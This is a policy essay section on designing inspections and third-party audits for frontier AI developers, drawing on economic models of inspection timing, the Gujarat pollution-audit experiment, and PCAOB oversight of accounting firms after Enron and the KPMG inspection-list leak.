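Fixed dates cost more partly because the firm knows it won't be inspected for a while after each visit, and a breach in that period may end undetected before the next one. The lump sums add to the cost because they reduce what even an honest firm expects to keep, which leaves the regulator less to take from a dishonest one.

The gap widens when compliance changes quickly. If events come every two months instead of once a year, the fixed schedule requires a visit every 4 months, while random visits drop to one every 39 months. Frontier developers change their models and safeguards within weeks, so they are closer to this case. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper from when Achim published as Wagner, showed that a larger maximum penalty also helps a regulator on a fixed schedule. With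 events once a year and a maximum penalty of $3 billion, that regulator would need to visit only every 28 months.

Some regulators cannot impose fines and can only grant or withhold approval. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) studies this case, again assuming that the regulator cannot commit to an inspection plan in advance. The regulator pauses after every inspection. A firm that has just passed lets its effort slip, and once the regulator's trust has fallen far enough, it starts to inspect at random. A firm that has just failed loses its approval. If it gives up, the regulator never returns. If it works to recover, the regulator returns at a predictable date, when the firm has become likely enough to pass. Cheaper inspections can make things worse, because a firm that expects constant checks benefits less from approval and works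 less hard to keep it. A regulator whose main power over an AI developer is to withhold approval for a model is in roughly this position.

### When the regulator also wants to learn

In Achim and Knoepfle's model of fines, the firm's own reports keep the regulator fully informed. Varas and colleagues' model has no reports or fines. The regulator can commit to an inspection policy and publishes what it finds, and the firm earns more when the public thinks well of it. The firm keeps up its effort if, on average, the next inspection comes soon enough for today's effort still to show.

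Take events once a year and a 10% discount rate again, and suppose that full effort costs 45% of what the firm gains from a good reputation compared with a bad one. Each of the schedules below then gives the firm just enough reason to keep up its effort:

| Schedule | Average gap between inspections |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 7.6 months |
| Random, with the same chance at any time | 10.9 months |
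| No visits for three months, then a 32% chance of an immediate visit, then random | 10.5 months |

If the regulator cares only about firms' effort, a purely random schedule is cheapest. But a random visit may come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues prove that a regulator that also values the information should generally wait a while after each inspection, then inspect some firms as soon as the waiting period ends and the others at random times after that. Fixed dates are best where firms would behave fairly well anyway and the regulator mainly wants to know the facts. Varas and colleagues give the examples of restaurant hygiene, which inspectors check at random, and aircraft, which go in for checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

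Achim and Knoepfle think self-reporting can make random visits better than scheduled ones, because the firm's reports already give the regulator the information. This works only if the firm knows its own state, and an AI developer may not. Regulators therefore have to make some visits to learn about the developer, with enough time and preparation to do so.

The best timing for inspections also depends on what the firm's effort is supposed to achieve. According to Achim and Knoepfle, Ball and Knoepfle showed in 2023 that a regulator able to commit to an inspection policy should inspect at random when the firm has to avoid a breakdown and at fixed dates when it has to achieve a breakthrough.

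An inspection six months away does little to deter a nuclear plant guard from sleeping on duty, because an accident may happen before the inspector arrives. Only the chance of a visit tonight will keep him awake. A fixed date does work against an entrepreneur who spends investors' money on himself, because this delays the breakthrough, so the project is still running when the date arrives and the investors find out.

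Most of a developer's safety work resembles the guard's because it aims to prevent harm, as when the developer protects model weights or monitors what its internal models do. A promise to build a better safeguard by next summer is more like the entrepreneur's project, and a review date known in advance suits it well.

### When safety gets more expensive

Fallah and Jordan (2024), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, show that higher safety costs need not call for more inspections when the party that orders the inspections also sets the reward, even though the firm then has more to gain by neglecting safety. In their model, a buyer pays a firm for a service and may check whether it followed safety rules. The firm loses its payment if an inspection finds neglect, or if the neglect causes visible harm first.

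Suppose the payment is $100 million, the safety measures cost $20 million, and neglect causes visible harm 10% of the time. A firm that complies keeps $80 million. Without inspections, a firm that neglects safety expects to keep $90 million, so the buyer must inspect at least 11% of the time. If the cost of safety rises to $30 million, the inspection rate has to double to 22%. If the buyer then raises the payment to $150 million, 11% is enough again, and at $200 million the required rate falls below 6%. Fallah and Jordan find that as safety gets costlier, the best payment goes up, while the best inspection rate may rise or fall.

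Governments that buy AI services could use this directly. A regulator doesn't pay developers, so the closest reward it can offer is quick permission to release a model. However, when neglect rarely causes visible harm, as is usual with the dangers that safety frameworks cover, no share of the proceeds will keep a firm operating safely without inspections.

When firms differ only in how much they cost to inspect, the buyer may spend its whole budget on the cheap ones and never visit many of the others, so a firm gains by making itself expensive to inspect. A developer could do this with slow security clearances, a single reading room or logs that only its own software can open. The regulator can make this less effective by setting each developer's inspection rate before it knows the cost, and by billing the developer for the extra time.

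### Making a random schedule believable

Achim and Knoepfle describe two ways for a regulator to get most of the benefit of commitment. The first is to have one body draw the inspection dates and another carry out the visits. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, schedules the audits, and the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, carries them out. The body that draws the dates does not pay for the visits, so it has no reason to skip any. Handing the whole job to a contractor would not help, because the contractor would also be tempted to skip visits. The second way is to reimburse the regulator, which works only if the payment matches the true cost. A regulator that is paid too little still has a reason to skip visits, and one that is paid too much will inspect more than it should.

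The other way is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the results. No firm knows when it will be inspected, but anyone can count the reports. The Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities that the agency had inspected in the year to April 2021. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, publishes roughly 100 to 300 reports a year. When that board announced more random selection in 2020, Wagner and Knoepfle worried because it was also weakening its reporting standards, and their theory warns against random inspections that outsiders cannot count.

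There are perhaps six frontier developers, too few for a regulator to sample, but it can sample the thousands of access approvals, closed alerts and test runs inside each company. The developer would number its records and file the list with the body that runs the draw. That body could then use a public formula to pick records based on, say, the next state lottery result, so that anyone with the list could confirm that the regulator had not chosen the easy ones. The company would have to hand over the selected records the same day.

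### A calendar for one developer

| Part | Timing | What inspectors examine | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | Same month every year, announced | Approval rules, the framework itself, progress on promised safeguards | Achim and Knoepfle on visible dates; Ball and Knoepfle on breakthroughs |
| Record draws | Monthly | 30 to 60 randomly chosen records | Lazear on spreading checks |
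| Surprise visits | Random, 1.6 a year on average | Monitoring, protection of weights, incident records | Ball and Knoepfle on breakdowns; Achim and Knoepfle on commitment |
| New-model visit | Before staff outside the testing team get access | Capability tests and safeguards | Varas and colleagues on the value of information |
| Incident visit | Within days, with a dated return visit | Extent of the harm, then the repair | Achim and Knoepfle on recovery after failure |

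The yearly review covers things that change slowly, such as who may block a release. Its main advantage is that everyone will notice if it does not take place. Giving companies time to prepare is not much of a problem either, because a company can hardly rewrite its approval rules for one week and change them back without leaving evidence.

The monthly draws deter widespread sloppiness. If 20 of the month's 400 records are wrong, a draw of 30 will include at least one of them about four times in five, and a draw of 60 will 96% of the time. The draws do little to deter a single serious lie, because one false record among 400 has a 7.5% chance of turning up in a draw of 30. Even if the inspector always recognized it, a $1.5 billion fine would come to an expected $112.5 million, less than the $300 million that skipping an important test was worth in the earlier example.

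Inspectors should always visit to check the tests on a new model. A new model makes much of what the regulator learned on its last visit out of date, so any waiting period after that visit should end when the new model arrives. The developer will know that inspectors are coming and will prepare by running the tests, which is what the regulator wants.

The trigger is the weak point because a company could call a new model an update, or let staff use it before telling anyone. The trigger should therefore be a measurable event, such as the first request from outside the testing team. Every monthly draw should also include access records so that inspectors can spot unannounced models.

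Surprise visits cover the period after launch, when a company might relax its monitoring. If a regulator decides by a random draw each month, with a 2-in-15 chance of a visit, it will make an average of 1.6 visits a year. This matches the combined rate from the previous section for monitoring, weights and incident records. Half the visits would go to monitoring, a quarter to weights and a quarter to incident records. The theory would allow a visit-free period after each visit, but a long gap would be unwise at a company whose systems change monthly.

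After an incident, the regulator should inspect the developer to find out how serious it is, even if the developer has already admitted fault. It can then suspend surprise visits to the affected area while the developer makes repairs, and continue them elsewhere. The regulator should set a date for the return visit so that the developer has a deadline and the public can see whether the regulator went back.

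At $5 million for each full inspection and three new models a year, this calendar costs about $28 million per developer, not counting the monthly draws and any incidents. The division in the previous section cost $16 million, but it relied on fines large enough that most new models could go uninspected. If the legislature will not let a separate body run the draw and publish its counts, the regulator should replace the surprise visits with scheduled ones and expect to make more of them.

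## Pollution audits in Gujarat: what happened when auditors stopped being paid by the firms they audited

The deterrence calculations so far assume that inspectors report the violations they find, but an auditor who wants the same company's business next year has a reason to keep quiet. Some of the best evidence on how often auditors do so, and on what stops them, comes from textile mills in western India.

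In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with technical degrees, could audit at most 15 plants a year and had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor that filed a false report.

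Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the visits, samples and laboratory work for a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At that price, some auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported. The board only skimmed the reports because it thought they were useless for enforcement. Industry sued to end the audits, complaining that the board never followed up on them, and lost.

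### Four changes at once

The four economists (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan) worked with the board to redesign the audits for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
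- the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to do the work and keep a small profit;
- engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class themselves, went back unannounced and measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

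Each change fixes a problem that the others would leave. If the regulator only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If it only re-checked readings, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win clients. If it only assigned auditors by lottery, the old fee would not cover the cost of taking samples.

### What the auditors reported and what the re-checks found

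Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. The most striking results were for suspended particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors chosen by the plants reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, and 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

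A reading just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously low. An auditor can also write one down without paying to measure anything, which probably explains why the re-checks found both more very clean plants and more dirty plants than the auditors did.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
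| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant under the old ones. The difference therefore cannot be due to the better terms attracting more honest auditors.

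Duflo and colleagues had too few plants (473) to test each change separately, but they have weaker evidence on two of them, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual spread among the re-checked readings) when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened under the old rules. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules soon after a re-check at one of their clients, presumably because they realized that someone might check their work there too.

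### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste draws out of a river, was about 200 milligrams per liter in the plants' final wastewater. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per liter, twice the limit of 30.

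However, the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which may be because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than one in ten cases when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when they found pollution at more than ten times the limit.

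The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants audited under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the overall fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were dirty too. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, and warn that both numbers depend on strong assumptions.

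### More inspections, sent at random

The board also inspected plants itself, and during the same years the economists tested whether more visits would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that they doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose for itself. When it chose, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but it might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the economists estimate that inspections the board assigns make plants cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random ones. This is consistent with how the board penalizes plants. A random visit usually finds a plant that is clean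 or slightly over the limit and will face little penalty, while a targeted visit is more likely to find one the board is willing to shut.

The board did this well even though, according to the 2018 paper, it had poor information about each plant's pollution. The paper also finds that better monitoring, which honest audits could supply, would reduce emissions. Together, the two experiments suggest that a regulator short of money should improve its information before it adds visits.

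The 2018 result doesn't weaken the case for surprise inspections, because a regulator can use judgment to decide whom to inspect and still pick the date at random. But it is evidence against choosing every record at random. The calendar in the previous section had inspectors draw 30 to 60 of an AI developer's records by lottery each month. They would probably find more problems if they picked half of those records on suspicion. Random picks would still be useful as a check on the inspectors, who could otherwise choose to leave something alone.

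### What silence is worth

Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that collusion between a supervisor and the person being supervised can greatly reduce both supervision and the flow of information up the chain of command. In an audit, the firm can pay the auditor to hide findings from the regulator.

Suppose a plant would lose $2,000 if its auditor reported a violation (an invented figure). The plant would pay up to $2,000 for a clean report, so an auditor whom nobody checks will report the violation only if honesty is worth at least that much to them. The regulator could offer a bounty of $2,000 for each violation reported. A team that found violations at six of its 15 plants would then collect $12,000 a year, almost as much as its fees. Much of that would go to auditors who would have told the truth anyway. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing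 collusion*, point out that a regulator that cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes, so it may prefer to tolerate some collusion.

Suppose the regulator re-checks one report in five, and that a re-check always exposes a false report, after which the audit team loses its license. At the experiment's fee, a team clears about $100 on each textile plant, or $1,500 a year on 15. If it expects to earn that indefinitely and discounts future income at 10% a year, the license is worth $15,000, so a false report costs the team an expected $3,000. The plant will now pay at most $1,600 for a false report, because one time in five the re-check exposes it anyway, so no bribe is acceptable to both sides. At $800 each, three re-checks a year cost the regulator $2,400, instead of $12,000 for re-checking all 15 reports.

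In general, if r is the chance of a re-check, L the value of the license and F the firm's penalty, a bribe cannot work when

r × L ≥ (1 − r) × F.

Here r has to be at least 12%, so an occasional second look can be enough. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion: the best contract may send in external auditors at random. It assumes that internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but never collude.

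Heavier penalties can backfire by making bribery worthwhile. If the legislature doubles the plant's penalty to $4,000, the plant will pay up to $3,200 for silence. The auditor still expects to lose only $3,000, so the two can strike a deal. Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 paper makes the general point that a harsher punishment for the firm raises the bribe it can offer, and so the cost of keeping auditors honest. The regulator can offset this by fining a plant caught with a false report an extra $1,000, which brings its best offer back down to $3,000.

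Firms can also pay auditors not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying them to hide a finding, and concludes that the person in charge can ignore the first kind of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Paying auditors not to look seems to have been common under Gujarat's old system, since many audits cost less than the sampling would have. Re-checks address both kinds, because a second measurement exposes a wrong number whether the auditor hid the right one or never took a measurement.

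The auditors in the experiment behaved better than this arithmetic predicts. They knew the scheme would last only two years, so staying on it was worth much less than $15,000 to them. Perhaps they feared losing their certificates, or found it awkward to solicit a bribe from a plant they had never dealt with.

### Limits of the experiment

The most serious limit is that the experiment tested the four changes only as a package. A government that copied just one would be relying on economic reasoning about the effect of leaving out the others.

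Measuring chimney gas is also an easy kind of audit, because auditors and colleges used the same equipment at the same spot and compared their readings with a fixed limit. Two years may be too short to show whether the results would last. Duflo and colleagues mention that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they checked.

In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit, a similar share to plants under the old rules. Some were no longer eligible, but others may have preferred to risk a penalty rather than have their pollution reported honestly. A regulator overseeing six AI developers would have less trouble with missing audits, because it would notice them immediately.

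India has since adopted part of the design nationally. Under the Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, a designated agency certifies and oversees auditors, who are assigned at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). The audits supplement government inspections but do not replace them (*Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, 2025). If the reasoning behind the Gujarat package is right, random assignment will do little good unless fees are also kept high enough to pay for real sampling.

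### What half a dozen AI developers could borrow

Pooled payment is the easiest change to copy, because it works as well for six firms as for 473. Developers would pay a levy to a public body, which would pay the auditors. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money, so the experiment did not test whether firms would accept a levy. Laws that let developers hire and pay their own auditors repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

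The fee is harder to set for AI audits. A flat fee worked in Gujarat because the cost of a set of samples was easy to look up. There is no standard price for auditing an AI developer, and a flat fee would tempt the auditor to run fewer tests. The public body could instead agree on a work plan, pay for the hours and computing it requires, and compare the bills across developers.

Random assignment would matter less for AI developers than it did in Gujarat. If only four firms are competent to do the work, a lottery gives each developer one chance in four of drawing the most lenient, and in so small a field everyone will know which firm that is. It matters more that the developer can neither choose its auditor nor dismiss it, because then a lenient auditor wins no extra work. A regulator could achieve this by appointing auditors itself. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a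 year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an AI developer's systems surely take at least as long to learn.

Assigning auditors to developers doesn't keep them independent if they can earn money from the developer in some other way, such as a contract to test its next model. The obvious remedy is to bar auditors from selling other services to any developer they might be assigned to, which, with six developers, means all of them. Specialist evaluation firms, which often depend on such contracts, would have to give up either the contracts or auditing, and some of the best-qualified auditors might choose to keep the contracts. A regulator might reasonably allow the contracts at first, while auditors are scarce, if it pays for thorough re-checks.

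Re-checks are probably the most valuable of the four, but one in five would be far too few for AI developers. In the earlier example, a developer faces a $1.5 billion fine for skipping a test. Suppose its auditor makes $20 million a year, so the auditor's license is worth $200 million. By the same formula, the regulator would have to re-check 88% of audits, even if re-checks never missed a false report. If they exposed only half of false reports, even re-checking every audit would not be enough.

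Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator can afford to re-check part of every audit. If these re-checks catch half of the false reports, an extra fine of $1.3 billion for a developer caught with one is enough to make a deal with its auditor unprofitable. The fine would have to apply to deals made with favors as well as cash, since a developer is more likely to offer its auditor a future contract or a job than a bribe. The people who re-check audits should also come from a body that no developer pays, ideally the state, though regulators can be captured too.

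A second team also needs access to what the auditor tested. In Gujarat, the median re-check came ten days after the audit, and the plant could still be measured. A developer may have changed its model by then, so it would have to keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested, along with the logs.

Even then, two honest teams will get different results. If a model has a 12% chance of completing each of 100 hacking tasks, two runs will typically differ by four or five tasks by chance alone. The Gujarat researchers could detect skewed results despite that sort of noise because they had thousands of readings. A regulator with only a few audits a year could not tell from test scores whether an auditor was skewing its results. It could tell from details that have exact answers, such as the date of a test, the number of attempts the testers allowed or the name of whoever approved a release.

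Accuracy pay has the same limit, because a regulator can pay for correct dates but has no true value against which to score an auditor's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Ranking auditors by quarters is also meaningless when there are only four of them. A theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests a better basis for a bonus. The person in charge secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this with the planted false records suggested earlier for testing inspectors, and increase an auditor's bonus with the share found. The bonus should stay modest, because auditors would look hardest for the kinds of error that a regulator knows how to plant, and a developer's most dangerous mistake may be of a kind that nobody has thought of yet.

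## Accounting after Enron: inspecting the auditors

In Gujarat, engineering colleges re-measured a fifth of the auditors' readings for two years, until the experiment ended. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has been a permanent body for re-checking auditors' work since 2002. American companies still pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB's record shows what re-checking can do while that conflict of interest remains.

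### How Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by almost $600 million. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts for those years. It had audited Enron since the company was formed in 1985. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken on much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor, and Andersen staff had permanent desks in Enron's building.

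Andersen found problems in Enron's accounts, and in 1997 it asked Enron to correct its profits by $51 million. Enron refused. Andersen signed the accounts anyway, judging the sum too small to matter, although Enron's profit that year was only $105 million. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed dropping Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. The next month Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass was an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

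Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the Houston partner who ran the audit had built his career on it. In June 2026, the PCAOB's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, summed up the usual diagnosis in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*: partners had strong financial incentives of their own, local offices had drifted away from the firm's center, and auditors did not reliably adopt the right accounting answer even when they knew it.

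### What Congress changed in 2002

One case cannot show which of these weaknesses mattered most. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress acted on nearly all of them.

| Andersen and Enron | Rule since 2002 | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Other work earned more than the audit | Auditors may not keep a client's books, design its accounting systems, value its assets or do its internal audit | Tax advice and some other services, if the audit committee approves them in advance |
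| 16 years with one client | The lead partner must hand over after five years | The firm can stay indefinitely |
| Former auditors ran the client's accounts | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year | Moves by junior staff, and later moves by anyone |
| Managers dealt with the auditor | An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The company still pays |
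| The profession reviewed itself | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, appoints the board and approves its budget |

These rules do not always work as intended. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, they valued keeping the same audit team, which rotation interrupts. They also relied on managers for details of any extra services they had to approve. Firms also break the independence rules. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), the most common independence lapses involved financial or business ties and the audit committee's advance approval.

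The inspectors' own pay is better protected from pressure by the firms they inspect. The board's main source of money is a levy on public companies and brokers, which the SEC (2026) set at $306 million for 2026. Audit firms therefore cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere.

### Which audits the board looks at again

The board must inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Six firms currently require annual inspection. In 2025 the board inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*.

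Inspectors chose 64 of KPMG's audits that year. They picked 48 because something about the company or the audit looked risky and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to study particular topics. Inspectors then read only the parts of each file that they thought were hardest or most error-prone. They count an audit as deficient if the auditor signed without enough evidence for its opinion, which doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public filings but don't have access to the company's books or managers.

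Over the three years to 2025, 22% of the KPMG audits that inspectors selected as risky were deficient, compared with 11% of the others. This fits the finding from Gujarat that inspectors find more problems when they choose whom to inspect than when the choice is random. However, only the randomly chosen audits can show how good a firm's ordinary audits are, and 12 a year is too few. If one in five of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still include no deficient audits about 7% of the time.

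The overall results have improved sharply, as figures from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, show:

| Share of inspected audits found deficient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

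EY credits its better inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests instead that the regulator may have softened. It puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that chance explains the fall in the Big Four's combined deficiency rate from 20% to 8%. A firm can confidentially contest draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them. The board dated all four firms' reports on the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from May 21 to July 22, with EY's last. The post acknowledges that its explanation is speculation about a confidential process.

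Inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The Big Four's fault rate has also swung before. It was 12% in 2020, as Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports, and 26% two years later. Part of the movement probably comes from which files inspectors chose and how strictly they read them, because audits are unlikely to have become that much worse and then that much better in five years. The board could measure changes in strictness by having inspectors regrade some old files without seeing the original verdict.

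### A weaker board

The House of Representatives voted to abolish the board in 2025, but the Senate dropped the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget by 9.4% for 2026, to $362 million. The board has asked for $350 million for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August 2026 it announced it would close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Logothetis retired from EY in 2019 after 40 years there. This gives him experience the job needs, but also makes it important to know who decides on findings about EY.

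Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual files to confirm that it works. He argues that the board now judges whole firms from a non-statistical sample of audits. Andersen's history supports his focus on the system, because an expert at the firm gave the right answer and the system let the client get rid of him. The danger is that inspectors will approve procedures that look good only on paper. Logothetis has promised to keep reviewing files, but the number reviewed will change.

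### Whether inspections improve audits

The most careful evidence comes from the board's gradual start. It inspected the Big Four in a limited way in 2003, began full inspections of large firms in 2004 and reached the small ones over three years. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies whose auditors had already been inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting or, for some foreign companies, were outside the first rounds. They measured how far share prices moved when profits were better or worse than expected, because investors react more to numbers they trust.

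Investors' reactions grew after the first reports and again after the full inspections. The increase came mainly from profitable companies and did not depend on former Andersen clients. Gipper and colleagues call it economically significant but do not weigh it against the cost of inspections. Two of the three researchers also held positions at the PCAOB, and investors' trust is only indirect evidence about audits.

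Other studies look at the audits themselves. Some foreign governments bar the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, and *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* finds better audits among foreign audit firms that the PCAOB can inspect. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, find that after inspectors criticize a firm's checks on clients' internal controls, the firm reports more clients' controls as inadequate. But *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* uses public data to infer which audits the PCAOB inspected, and finds no link between those inspections and later corrections to the companies' accounts.

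Auditors also spend more time on clients they think inspectors will choose, and some offices seem to take that time from other clients, according to *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* (Niccum, 2024). *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (Aobdia and Petacchi) finds that effort also responds to firms' own internal inspections, with teams easing off after a good rating. Inspections seem to improve audits, but some of the improvement comes from moving effort from one audit to another.

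Critics quoted by Gipper and colleagues call the inspections "inefficient and dysfunctional", and the firms' behavior lends some support to the complaint about box-ticking. KPMG trained staff to give inspectors the "best first answer", believing that the first answer affected whether inspectors would find a deficiency.

Penalties for auditors are small. Fines totaled $17.9 million in 2025, of which 93% fell on firms and people outside the United States, according to BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*. That leaves about $1.3 million for the whole American profession. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron papers, and the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, too late to save the firm. The companies audited by the four remaining large firms make up about 80% of the American stock market's value, so a threat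 to close another is hard to believe.

### What KPMG gained from knowing the list

In its 2013 inspections, the board found 23 of 50 KPMG audits deficient. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a board official who had inspected it. He left the board in April 2015, taking confidential files, and started at KPMG in May. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) records that on his second day a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

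The files included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015. It was of little use, because KPMG had already locked all but two of the audit files against changes. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry at missing a promotion, read the next list, of 13 names, over the phone to a former colleague who had moved to KPMG. KPMG had signed off on those audits but still had some of the 45 days that the rules then allowed for tidying the files. Partners had a team go through the papers for seven of the banks and suggest changes, under the pretense of a routine review of 35 banks.

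That year, inspectors had no criticism of KPMG's audits of banks' general reserves for bad loans, which had been its weak spot, and they singled out two of the doctored files as especially good work. After KPMG reported the leak, the board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks instead and found six deficient on loan reserves. The comparison is rough, because the banks were different and inspectors probably read more closely after a scandal. Even so, in terms of the deterrence condition, the leak left the inspection rate unchanged and cut the detection probability to almost nothing. Investors who relied on those audits gained nothing from the changes to the files, because the audit work was already over.

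In 2017 Wada passed on the full list. One partner who received a warning became suspicious, and her concerns reached the firm's leaders. The audits were still under way when Wada shared the list, so KPMG could have done better work on them. An AI regulator can therefore safely announce a visit to check tests that a developer has yet to run, but a developer that learns only after testing which records inspectors will read can improve only the records.

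KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). That was roughly two days of its American revenue. The firm now locks its files within two business days. Six people had pleaded guilty or been found guilty, but a court ruling in another case undid the convictions. Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* quotes prosecutors conceding that the leaked inspection list was not "property" under the fraud laws, because it had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". An AI law should make leaking or using an inspection plan a crime in itself.

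### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of frontier developers. Government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A register like California's or a federal license can establish who may do audits, but someone also has to review the audits themselves.

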